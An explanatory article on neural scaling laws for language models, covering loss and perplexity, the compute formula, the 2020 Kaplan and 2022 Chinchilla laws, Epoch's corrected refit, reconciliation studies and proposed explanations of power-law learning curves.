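# Neural scaling laws as a stage in AI progress: what they predicted and what they left unexplained

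## How language models are trained and how their progress is measured

A neural scaling law is an equation that predicts how well a neural network will perform from its size, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. To find one, researchers train many small networks, measure their performance, fit a curve to the results and extend it to larger networks that nobody has built yet. The best-known scaling laws date from 2020 and 2022 and concern large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Wolfe explains in *Scaling Laws for LLMs* that a large training run is expensive and a company usually gets one attempt at it, so a forecast from cheap runs gives some confidence that the money will buy a better model.

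The "performance" in these equations has a technical meaning. It is the model's error at predicting text, which researchers call the loss.

### Tokens, parameters and the loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words or punctuation marks. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its tokenizer turned 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens. Companies also charge for the use of models by the token. For Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens that a user sends and $40 per million that the model generates, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026).

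A language model takes a sequence of tokens and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The result depends on the model's parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the network. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion of them. Training starts with random parameters and repeats the same step a very large number of times. In each step, the model computes next-token probabilities throughout some text, and an algorithm then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that raises the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next token at every position.

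Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to turn such predictions into a loss by averaging the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that came next. For example, two models might assign the following invented probabilities to the tokens in "The train leaves at noon", where each word is one token.

| True next token | Model A: probability | Model A: −ln | Model B: probability | Model B: −ln |
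|---|---|---|---|---|
| train | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.03 | 3.51 |
| leaves | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| at | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| noon | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Average (the loss) | | 2.48 | | 1.98 |

The negative logarithm measures how unexpected a token was. It is zero if the model gave the token a probability of 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Measured in nats, the loss per token is 2.48 for model A and 1.98 for model B, the better predictor. Some sources instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the loss. Model A has a perplexity of 11.9 and model B has one of 7.3. A perplexity of 12 means that the uncertainty in the model's predictions is, on average, the same as in a choice among twelve equally likely tokens. "Log-perplexity", the term in OpenAI's recent publications, is another name for the loss.

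No model could bring the loss on this sentence to zero, because the first four words don't determine what time the train left. The loss that remains even for the best possible model is called the irreducible loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, give it a separate term in their equation and interpret it as the entropy of natural text, meaning the unpredictability of the text itself. Its size is hard to establish for a given body of text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in the company's November 2026 post *Perplexity and Intelligence* that OpenAI does not know the irreducible loss for the data on which it tracks its own models.

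Researchers normally measure the loss on held-out text, which the model has not seen in training, because a model could score well on familiar text by memorising it. Kaplan and colleagues held out 660 million of their tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues instead used a smoothed version of the training loss. This worked because their runs stopped before using up the available text, so each passage was new to the model when it reached it.

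A loss is hard to interpret without knowing the text and tokenizer used to measure it. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) point out that a single held-out collection mixes many kinds of writing, and they built a benchmark that scores a model separately on 546 domains of English and code. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI's current figures come from a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, so they should not be compared with the losses Kaplan and colleagues measured on web pages.

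The tokenizer also affects the average surprise because it determines how many tokens the total is divided by. If "at noon" were a single token in the example above, and model A gave it the same combined probability (0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025), the total surprise would stay at 9.90 nats. But the average would rise from 2.48 to 3.30, because it would be taken over three tokens instead of four, even though the model predicted the sentence equally well. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested that companies with different tokenizers may need to report bits per byte, which divides the total surprise by the length of the raw text. His statement appears in Zvi's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

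### Training compute and straight lines on logarithmic axes

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues derive a simple estimate. To process one token, the network performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which finds out how to change each parameter, costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so for a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens

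$$C \approx 6ND.$$

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³, FLOP. A machine performing a thousand trillion operations per second would need ten years to do this. The formula is approximate. For Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, it gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, while Hoffmann and colleagues put the figure at 5.76 × 10²³.

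A smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. Meta's LLaMA-3 8B, a 2024 model, has 8 billion parameters, less than a twentieth as many as GPT-3, but it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). By the same formula, its training took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice as much as GPT-3's.

The relation between such quantities and the loss is, to a good approximation, a power law. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. Kaplan and colleagues found, for example, that each doubling of the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, provided that data and training time were not the limit. In symbols, a falling power law has the form $L = a x^{-p}$. Taking logarithms on both sides gives

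$$\log L = \log a - p \log x,$$

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −*p*. This is why papers on scaling plot their results on log-log axes, where each step along an axis stands for a multiplication (1, 10, 100) instead of an addition (1, 2, 3). If the points fall on a line over a wide range, the researcher can lay a ruler along them and read off a prediction for a model ten or a hundred times larger. In the 2020 paper some of the lines spanned more than seven orders of magnitude.

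A straight line on these axes shows diminishing returns, though it is easy to misread as steady progress. If an imaginary model has a loss of 4.0 and each doubling of its size multiplies the loss by 0.95, the first doubling lowers the loss by 0.20 nats. After ten doublings the model is about a thousand times larger and its loss is about 2.4. The next doubling adds about as many parameters as the first ten combined, but lowers the loss by only 0.12. Wolfe replots the 2020 results on linear axes to make this flattening visible, and remarks that much popular talk about scaling gets it backwards, since each further gain in quality takes far more resources than the last. The line also bends as a model nears the irreducible loss, because only the part of the loss above that floor can keep following the line.

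A scaling law also assumes that the type of network, the kind of data and the training method stay the same at every size. Improving any of these can shift the fitted line or change its slope, and the old fit does not predict when such improvements will come.

### The stages of a current model

Everything described so far belongs to pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text and code. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If given a question, it may answer it or may produce a list of further questions, like those on a page of exam exercises.

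Instruction tuning trains the model further on a much smaller set of examples that pair requests with good responses. This turns a system that continues documents into one that does what a user asks. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, the predecessor of ChatGPT, started from GPT-3 and combined instruction tuning with training on human judgments of the model's answers.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The scores can come from human preferences, as with InstructGPT, or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct or a program passes its tests.

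Reasoning at answer time does not change a model's parameters. The model writes out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before it gives its answer. A model trained by reinforcement learning to do this at length is called a reasoning model. Each extra token requires more inference compute, the compute a finished model uses when it answers. At roughly two operations per parameter per token, a thousand tokens of reasoning take about a hundred times as much compute as a ten-token reply. OpenAI built the choice between a quick answer and a longer one into GPT-5 (*Introducing GPT-5*, 2025).

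Researchers call all training after pretraining "post-training". Raschka says that pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge. He adds that the harness, the software around a model, lets it apply what it knows. Pachocki similarly says that pretraining creates latent abilities, which prompting, finetuning or reinforcement learning then elicit. Eliciting an ability means getting a model to show one that its base model already had, rather than teaching it a new one. Whether reinforcement learning only elicits abilities is disputed. Pachocki also allows that newer algorithms can blur the line between pretraining and the later phases.

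The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 covered only pretraining. Kaplan and colleagues used loss on text as their main measure of performance. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their equation to the final pretraining loss. They also tested their own model, Chinchilla, on a range of tasks, but the equation does not predict those scores. Neither paper has a term for the number of instruction examples, the amount of reinforcement learning or the length of a chain of thought.

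The loss could not have reflected the gains from some of these later methods anyway, because it measures how well a model predicts the next token of existing text, and the model has no chance to reason before predicting. Pachocki lists this among the weaknesses of the measure he advocates, noting that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower the perplexity, "even though it leads to a drastic increase in capabilities".

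For that reason the field also relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that give each model a score. The company Artificial Analysis, for example, combines nine benchmarks in its Intelligence Index, including tests of programming, scientific work and factual knowledge. Benchmarks measure what users care about more directly than the loss does, and they reflect the effects of every stage of training. But they go out of date quickly. OpenAI notes that the tests used at the time of GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated, with scores near the maximum, by about the time of GPT-4, and that running those two older models on most of today's tests would make little sense. The loss on the same text can keep falling for years, but a low loss does not prove that a model's statements are accurate, an objection that PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* attributes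 to Google DeepMind researchers.

### Timeline

- 2017: Joel Hestness, Sharan Narang and colleagues publish *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically*, which fits power laws to networks for translation, language, images and speech.
- 2018–2019: OpenAI releases GPT, with 117 million parameters, and GPT-2, with up to 1.5 billion.
- January 2020: Kaplan and colleagues publish power laws for the loss of language models.
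- May 2020: OpenAI presents GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters.
- March 2022: OpenAI publishes the InstructGPT paper, on training GPT-3 to follow instructions.
- March 2022: Hoffmann and colleagues revise the 2020 advice on model size and data, and present Chinchilla.
- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- September 2024: OpenAI previews o1, its first reasoning model.
- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with openly available parameters.
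- August 2025: OpenAI releases GPT-5.
- September 2026: OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together.
- November 2026: Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2, Google extends its Gemini 4 series with Neon, Carbon and Hydrogen (Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026)), and OpenAI follows GPT-6 Astra with the model in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

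### The question after 2022

Except for InstructGPT, the entries up to Chinchilla mostly concern larger or better-proportioned pretraining. Reasoning becomes prominent from o1 onwards, and *The demand for frontier intelligence*, a December 2026 report by OpenAI's economists, describes reasoning models as central to the capability gains of the previous two years. Pachocki nevertheless thinks surprising new abilities arise mainly from progress in pretraining. Zvi sees little difference in the same published losses between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, before pretraining began to improve again. These two readings have different implications for forecasting from the equations of 2020 and 2022, since it is unclear whether the gains after 2022 came from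 the regularity those equations describe or from methods they don't cover.

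## The power law for loss and the best use of compute

Researchers found power laws, which appear as straight lines on logarithmic axes, several years before anyone used them to plan a large language model. The broadest early evidence came from *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), a study at the Chinese company Baidu that measured how fast a network's error falls as its training set grows. Many theoretical derivations gave an error proportional to $m^{-0.5}$ or $m^{-1}$, where *m* is the number of training examples, so quadrupling the data should at least halve the error.

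The Baidu group tested this on translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task they trained a leading network on subsets of a large training set, each about twice the size of the last. At each size they searched for the version of the network that did best on a fixed validation set. The experiments used about 50 years of processor time. Error followed a power law in all four domains, but the exponents mostly lay between −0.07 and −0.35, much shallower than the theory predicted. With an exponent of −0.07, doubling the data removes less than 5% of the error. Better network designs lowered the error without making the exponent steeper.

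The power law held only over a limited range of dataset sizes. With very little data, a network did no better than guessing, and with enough data, Hestness and colleagues expected the error to level off at a floor set by the task. The error of a network of fixed size also levelled off, because the network ran out of capacity. In translation, the error of such a network closely followed a power law plus a constant.

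Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, put model size and data into one equation. With *N* for parameters and *D* for data, its core is

$$\epsilon(N, D) = \frac{a}{D^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{N^{\beta}} + c_\infty .$$

The equation divides the error into a part that more data would remove, a part that a larger model would remove, and a constant that neither would reduce. It also includes an extra factor for models so small that they guess at random. The researchers fitted the equation to scaled-down networks and used it to predict the error of larger ones. On one image collection and one collection of Wikipedia text, the prediction errors had a mean and standard deviation under 5%, although the fit had used at most a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data. The largest language model they tested had 41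 million parameters. They offered the equation as a good approximation and did not claim it was the true relation.

### The three laws of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, did the same over a much wider range for the Transformer, the type of network used in nearly all current language models. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their training sets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. Their parameter counts left out the embeddings, the tables that turn each token and each position in the text into numbers. The trends looked cleaner that way, and the choice later turned out to matter.

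They found one law for each resource:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \quad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4 \times 10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095}, \quad L(C) = \left(\frac{3.1 \times 10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}.$$

Here *L* is the loss in nats per token and *C* is the training compute in petaflop/s-days, a unit of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and ample data, the parameter law gives a loss of 2.30 nats per token. The large constants have no deeper meaning, since they depend on the tokenizer and vocabulary. The exponents determine how quickly the loss falls as scale increases.

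| Resource | Loss after doubling it | Loss after multiplying it by 10 | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (0.076) | × 0.95 | × 0.84 | about 9,100 times |
| Data (0.095) | × 0.94 | × 0.80 | about 1,500 times |
| Compute (0.050) | × 0.97 | × 0.89 | about 1,000,000 times |

Each law holds only when nothing else is in short supply. The parameter law describes models that train nearly to the end of their improvement on plentiful text. For the data law, the model has to be large and training has to stop once the loss on held-out text stops falling. The compute law assumes the best model size for each budget, enough data, and small batches (a batch is the text that a model processes between two adjustments of its parameters). Increasing one resource while another stays fixed soon brings little. Kaplan and colleagues joined parameters and data in a single equation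 to describe this,

$$L(N, D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D},$$

where $\alpha_N$ and $\alpha_D$ are the exponents for parameters and data, and $N_c$ and $D_c$ the large constants. From this equation they worked out that a model eight times larger needs only about five times the data to avoid overfitting, which means learning peculiarities of the training text that don't carry over to new text.

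The laws also assume a fixed setup, though some parts of it mattered less than others. At equal size, a network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Loss on text from other sources, such as books and Wikipedia, fell in parallel, staying higher by a roughly constant amount. The type of network made more difference. LSTMs, an older design, matched Transformers on the early tokens of a passage but fell behind on the later ones.

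The most consequential result for anyone planning a large model was how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. Since $C \approx 6ND$, a given budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew as $C^{0.73}$, which leaves $C^{0.27}$ for data. They advised training very large models and stopping while the loss was still about 10% above its final value. By their estimate, this took 65% less compute than reaching the same loss with a smaller model trained to within 2% of its own final loss.

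"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also identifies where its own laws must fail. A pure power law approaches zero as compute grows, so it must eventually fall below the irreducible loss. The laws contradict each other before that point. Under compute-efficient training, the amount of data grows so slowly that, according to the data law, the loss can fall only as about $C^{-0.03}$, where $C$ is compute. The compute law predicts a faster fall, as $C^{-0.050}$, so with enough compute it predicts a lower loss than the data law allows.

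The two lines cross at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days (about 9 × 10²³ FLOP), a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats, though these numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Kaplan and colleagues expected the laws to break down at or before this point. More speculatively, they suggested that a model at this point would have extracted all the reliable information in text, in which case 1.7 nats would be a rough estimate of the irreducible loss. They described the crossing as many orders of magnitude away, but training GPT-3, which OpenAI presented four months later, already used more than a third of the compute at which they had placed it.

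### Chinchilla and the equal split

After GPT-3, other companies built larger models but still trained them on about 300 billion tokens. DeepMind trained the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on about that many, and Microsoft and Nvidia trained a 530-billion-parameter model on 270 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind suspected that such models were too large for the amount of text they were trained on, so they re-examined how best to split compute between model size and training data. They trained more than 400 models, which ranged from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

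"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimated the best split of compute between model size and data in three ways. One method trained models of several fixed sizes for four different lengths each, then found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. By this method, the best model size and the best amount of data both grew as $C^{0.50}$, where $C$ is compute.

In another method, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" fixed the compute and varied the model size. It used nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of various sizes at each. The small models had too few parameters to make full use of their training text, and the large ones used up the budget after too little text. Plotted against model size, the final loss formed a valley, and its lowest point gave the compute-optimal size for that budget. The optimal number of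 parameters grew with compute as $C^{0.49}$, and the optimal amount of data as $C^{0.51}$.

Finally, they fitted an equation to all the final losses together:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

with *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. This has the same form as the 2019 equation of Rosenfeld and colleagues. *E* is the irreducible loss. The term with *N* is the penalty for having a finite model, even a perfectly trained one, and the term with *D* is the penalty for stopping after a finite amount of text.

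The best split follows from this equation in a few lines. At a fixed budget, 1% more parameters means 1% fewer tokens. The size penalty then shrinks by about α percent of itself and the data penalty grows by about β percent of itself. At the optimum these changes cancel:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Substituting $D = C/6N$ and solving for *N* gives

$$N_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

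If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half. The advice to grow model and data in equal proportion is therefore right only if the two penalties shrink at about the same rate. The fitted values give exponents of 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for data, which favour data somewhat more than those from the other two methods.

The two papers recommend quite different uses of the same extra money:

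| | Parameters, for 10 times the compute | Data, for 10 times the compute | Parameters, for 1,000 times the compute | Data, for 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | × 5.4 | × 1.9 | × 155 | × 6.5 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | × 3.2 | × 3.2 | × 32 | × 32 |

By DeepMind's estimates, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, should have been trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, about twelve times as many as OpenAI used. A trillion-parameter model would be the right choice only for a training run with more than 200 times Gopher's compute and 21 trillion tokens.

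To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute budget as Gopher. They had estimated that the best size for that budget was between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They gave Chinchilla 70 billion and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about one for Gopher. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in every part of the Pile, a varied collection of English text and code. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%, with Chinchilla doing better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On 62 BIG-bench tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Chinchilla also took much less compute to run because it was a quarter of Gopher's size.

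The comparison did not isolate the effect of the split. Chinchilla also used a newer version of the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, and kept a more precise copy of those parameters during training. When the DeepMind group tried these changes on a model with 680 million parameters, the loss was clearly lower, so they probably account for some of Chinchilla's lead. Chinchilla was also trained on four times as much text, which was more likely to have included passages from the test collections, so the group put less weight on the text-prediction results. There were also only two runs at this scale. A smaller experiment isolates the split better. At a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, the group trained a 4.7-billion-parameter model, the size that the 2020 law recommends, and a 2.8-billion-parameter model with the same proportions, the size that their own law recommends. The smaller model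 finished with the lower loss.

### An error in the fitted equation

The constants in the Chinchilla paper's equation imply about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20, in line with their other two methods. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI investigated this discrepancy in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have the original data, so they recovered the results of 240 training runs from a published scatter plot. The position of each point gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They then fitted the same equation to the recovered data.

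| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, *E* | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| *A* | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| *B* | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| α (model size) | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β (data) | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Growth of best model size with compute | $C^{0.45}$ | $C^{0.51}$ |
| Implied tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The discrepancy arose because the DeepMind group averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. This made the numbers so small that the fitting program, which adjusts the constants until the total error stops shrinking, stopped early. One of the lead authors confirmed this. The same mistake explains the paper's implausibly narrow margins of error, which Epoch estimated would have required some 600,000 training runs. The printed text also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at a typical 100 billion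 tokens.

The correction did not affect Chinchilla, because the model's size fits the two methods that did not depend on the equation. It strengthened the paper's main claim, since all three methods now agree on a nearly equal split. It also shows that such data give only a rough estimate of the irreducible loss, *E*, which moved by 0.12 nats with no new experiment. No model in the study came close enough to this floor to measure it directly. The similarity between the original 1.69 and the 1.7 nats that Kaplan and colleagues had conjectured therefore means little, and the two studies also used different texts and tokenizers.

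Putting Gopher and Chinchilla into the corrected equation shows what the better split achieved. These are calculated values, not measurements.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Penalty for finite size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Penalty for finite data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Total loss | 2.000 | 1.974 |

Gopher's size penalty was much smaller than its data penalty, while Chinchilla's two penalties were nearly equal. Chinchilla's total loss is only 0.026 nats, or 1.3%, lower than Gopher's, although it scores more than seven points higher on MMLU. Most of the loss is irreducible at this scale, so a small change in the total can be a considerable change in the part that training can still affect, which fell by 14% here.

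### Why the two papers disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement mainly on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Researchers usually lower it gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models, and the DeepMind group argued that losses measured partway through a run were too high because the learning rate hadn't yet come down, which made short training on little data seem worse than it is. The group also pointed to a slight bend in the relation between compute and the best loss, which makes projections from very small models misleading. Many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of DeepMind's had more than 500 million.

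Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the gap to the fact that Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of their counts of parameters and compute, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them. This hardly matters in a large model, but embedding tables grow more slowly than the rest of the network, so they take up a large share of a small model. Pearce and Song estimate that embeddings make up half of a model with about ten million other parameters. As a small model grows, that share shrinks, so the count without embeddings rises faster than the full count. Leaving embeddings out therefore makes the best model size appear to rise more steeply with compute than it does.

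To test whether leaving out the embeddings had a big enough effect to explain the 2020 paper's result, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla equation to generate artificial loss curves for 20 models over the range of sizes in that paper. When they analysed the curves without the embeddings, the exponent for the best model size was 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with Epoch's, compared with the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues had reported. Pearce and Song then trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. These runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

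They also tried several learning-rate schedules. Moving from the 2020 procedure to the DeepMind one raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, although Hoffmann and colleagues had expected it to fall. These models were tiny, so schedules may still matter more at larger sizes. The argument about embeddings is better supported, because it also follows from the arithmetic of how Transformers grow.

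The papers also seem to disagree about how quickly loss falls with compute. In the 2020 paper, the loss itself falls as $C^{-0.050}$, or as $C^{-0.057}$ before the correction for batch size. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the loss above the floor, $L - E$, falls as $C^{-0.178}$. The second exponent is larger partly because the same drop in loss is a larger fraction of $L - E$ than of $L$. Pearce and Song roughly reproduced the 2020 exponent from the Chinchilla equation by leaving out the embeddings, restricting model sizes to the 2020 range and fitting a curve without a floor.

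The 2020 curve has no floor, which makes a large difference at Chinchilla's scale. With ten times Chinchilla's compute at the best split, the curve with a floor predicts that reducible loss falls by a factor of 0.66, from 0.157 to 0.104 nats, and total loss falls from 1.974 to 1.921. Applying the 2020 factor of 0.89 to the whole loss would instead give 1.76, which is below the corrected irreducible loss. Both curves fit small models reasonably well because the reducible part is large at that scale and the floor is hard to detect. They diverge at larger scales, where companies most want to use them.

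### What kind of law this is

Kaplan and colleagues compared their equations to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing its molecules. The comparison suits the general form of the equations, in which loss falls as a power of model size and of data, with diminishing returns. Later groups have found the same form with other data and networks. Unlike the gas constant, however, the constants in these equations have not been stable. They change with the tokenizer and the text, and the Chinchilla constants changed when other researchers refitted the same runs.

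The advice drawn from the law changed even more. The 2020 paper favoured much larger models, while the 2022 paper favoured splitting additional compute equally between model size and training data, which at Chinchilla's scale meant about 20 tokens per parameter. But *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that this ratio is optimal only for minimising the training loss at a fixed training budget. Larger models also cost more to run, so a company that expects millions of users may prefer a smaller model trained for longer than is compute-optimal. Meta's LLaMA-3 8B had nearly 1,900 training tokens per parameter. Under the 20-to-1 rule, the same compute would have trained a model of about 77 billion parameters.

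Such overtraining can require little extra compute, because the compute needed to reach a given loss changes slowly near the optimal model size. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the optimal size needs at most about 20% more compute to reach the same loss, and they mentioned lower inference compute as a reason to choose a smaller one. The best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on the training text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite 2024 work by Bi and colleagues, who confirmed that model and data should grow roughly in proportion but found that higher-quality data called for fewer tokens per parameter.

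Even the form of the equation has needed an amendment. The Chinchilla equation adds the size penalty to the data penalty, so the benefit of extra text is the same for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, checked this at Meta on two large sets of training runs and found that it was not quite true. Increasing model size and data together lowered the loss by more than the separate gains added up to. The Chinchilla equation was accurate for ordinary combinations but off by several percent for the most lopsided ones, such as small models with a great deal of text. Their amended version raises the sum of the two penalties to a fitted power *k*:

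$$L(N, D) - E = \left(A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta}\right)^{k}.$$

With *k* = 1 this is the Chinchilla equation. Any other value makes the effects of size and data depend on each other, as they did in the 2020 equation. Kaplan and colleagues had mentioned a very similar expression, without the floor, in a footnote, but chose not to use it, partly because it needed an extra parameter.

The amendment helped most when predicting models somewhat beyond the fitted range. For larger amounts of data, the average error fell from 1.98% to 0.88% on one set of runs and from 1.44% to 0.58% on the other. For runs well beyond the range in both size and data, the evidence is mixed. The error fell from 5.17% to 0.70% on Meta's own runs but only from 2.46% to 2.31% on the other set, and these tests used three and seven runs, respectively. Errors of a few percent matter because the total loss consists mostly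 of the floor, and the best split depends on small differences in the rest. Extrapolated to frontier budgets, the two equations give token-to-parameter ratios that differ by as much as a factor of 100, so the 20-to-1 rule can't be assumed to hold at every scale.

Some statisticians doubted the power law itself. Deep learning papers often show only that the points fall near a straight line. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of the field, objects that most of these papers include no statistical tests and don't compare the power law with other kinds of curve. It concludes that the power law is only a good candidate. The comparisons by Epoch and Meta have since supplied some of the missing statistics, though they mostly compare power laws with other power laws.

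### Explanations of the power law

Several mechanisms could produce a power law, and one of the simplest is that some things in the data are much rarer than others. Imagine a learner that only memorises. It gets an item right if the item appeared in its training data and wrong otherwise. It will meet the common items almost at once and the rare ones much later. If the *i*-th most common item has a probability proportional to $i^{-(1+s)}$, then after *n* examples the learner has met roughly the $n^{1/(1+s)}$ most common items, and the probability of meeting one it doesn't know falls as

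$$n^{-s/(1+s)}.$$

For *s* = 1 this is the $n^{-0.5}$ of classical theory. For *s* = 0.1 it is about $n^{-0.09}$, close to the data exponent of 2020. This match proves nothing, since *s* could be chosen freely, but the example shows that a long tail of rare items alone can produce very slow learning. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) analysed a deliberately minimal model that can give a power law with any exponent, to find out whether such laws are universal or depend on how the data are distributed.

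Hoffmann and colleagues justified their equation with classical results on approximation and optimisation. For simple two-layer networks, theory predicts a size penalty proportional to $N^{-0.5}$, and the usual training algorithms reduce the data penalty no faster than $D^{-0.5}$. These results give a reason to expect a sum of two power laws, but they don't explain the fitted exponents, which are well below one half both before and after Epoch's correction.

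In more recent work, *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu derives two contributions to the loss from the structure of the Transformer. A language model's width is the number of values with which it represents each token. The model has to represent many more features of text than this, so the features share values and interfere with each other, an arrangement called superposition. Liu derives a contribution to the loss from this interference that is inversely proportional to the width. On this account, the layers mainly reduce error by averaging, much as the mean of many rough estimates is more accurate than a single estimate, and this gives a contribution inversely proportional to the depth.

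A Transformer's parameter count, leaving out embeddings, is proportional to its depth times the square of its width. If depth and width grow together, the count grows as the cube of either, so under this account both contributions fall as $N^{-1/3}$. The fitted exponents for model size, 0.339 and 0.348, are closer to one third than to the classical one half, and the mechanism is specific enough to examine in real networks. Still, the exponents were known before the theory, and other mechanisms might lead to the same number. A harder test would be to predict the exponent for a new kind of data or network before anyone had measured it.

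None of these explanations specifies where the floor lies. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) describes theoretical work that rigorously explains the power-law decline but not why the error levels off. Kaplan and colleagues listed the lack of a solid theory as the first caveat to their paper, because without one it is hard to know when the laws can be trusted.

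## Whether the law for loss held from GPT-3 to the models of 2026

No theory predicts where the scaling laws stop working, so researchers have to look for that point by testing. Fitting a curve to finished runs is a weak test, because an equation with five adjustable constants, such as Chinchilla's, can closely match every past result and still be wrong about a model ten times larger. A stronger test is to fit the curve to small runs and record the loss it predicts for a much larger model before training that model.

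*Predict before you train* (2026) applies this test to networks trained on particle-physics data. The researchers fitted a law to runs of at most 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, then trained five larger models, the largest with 113 times that compute. The predicted losses were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at worst.

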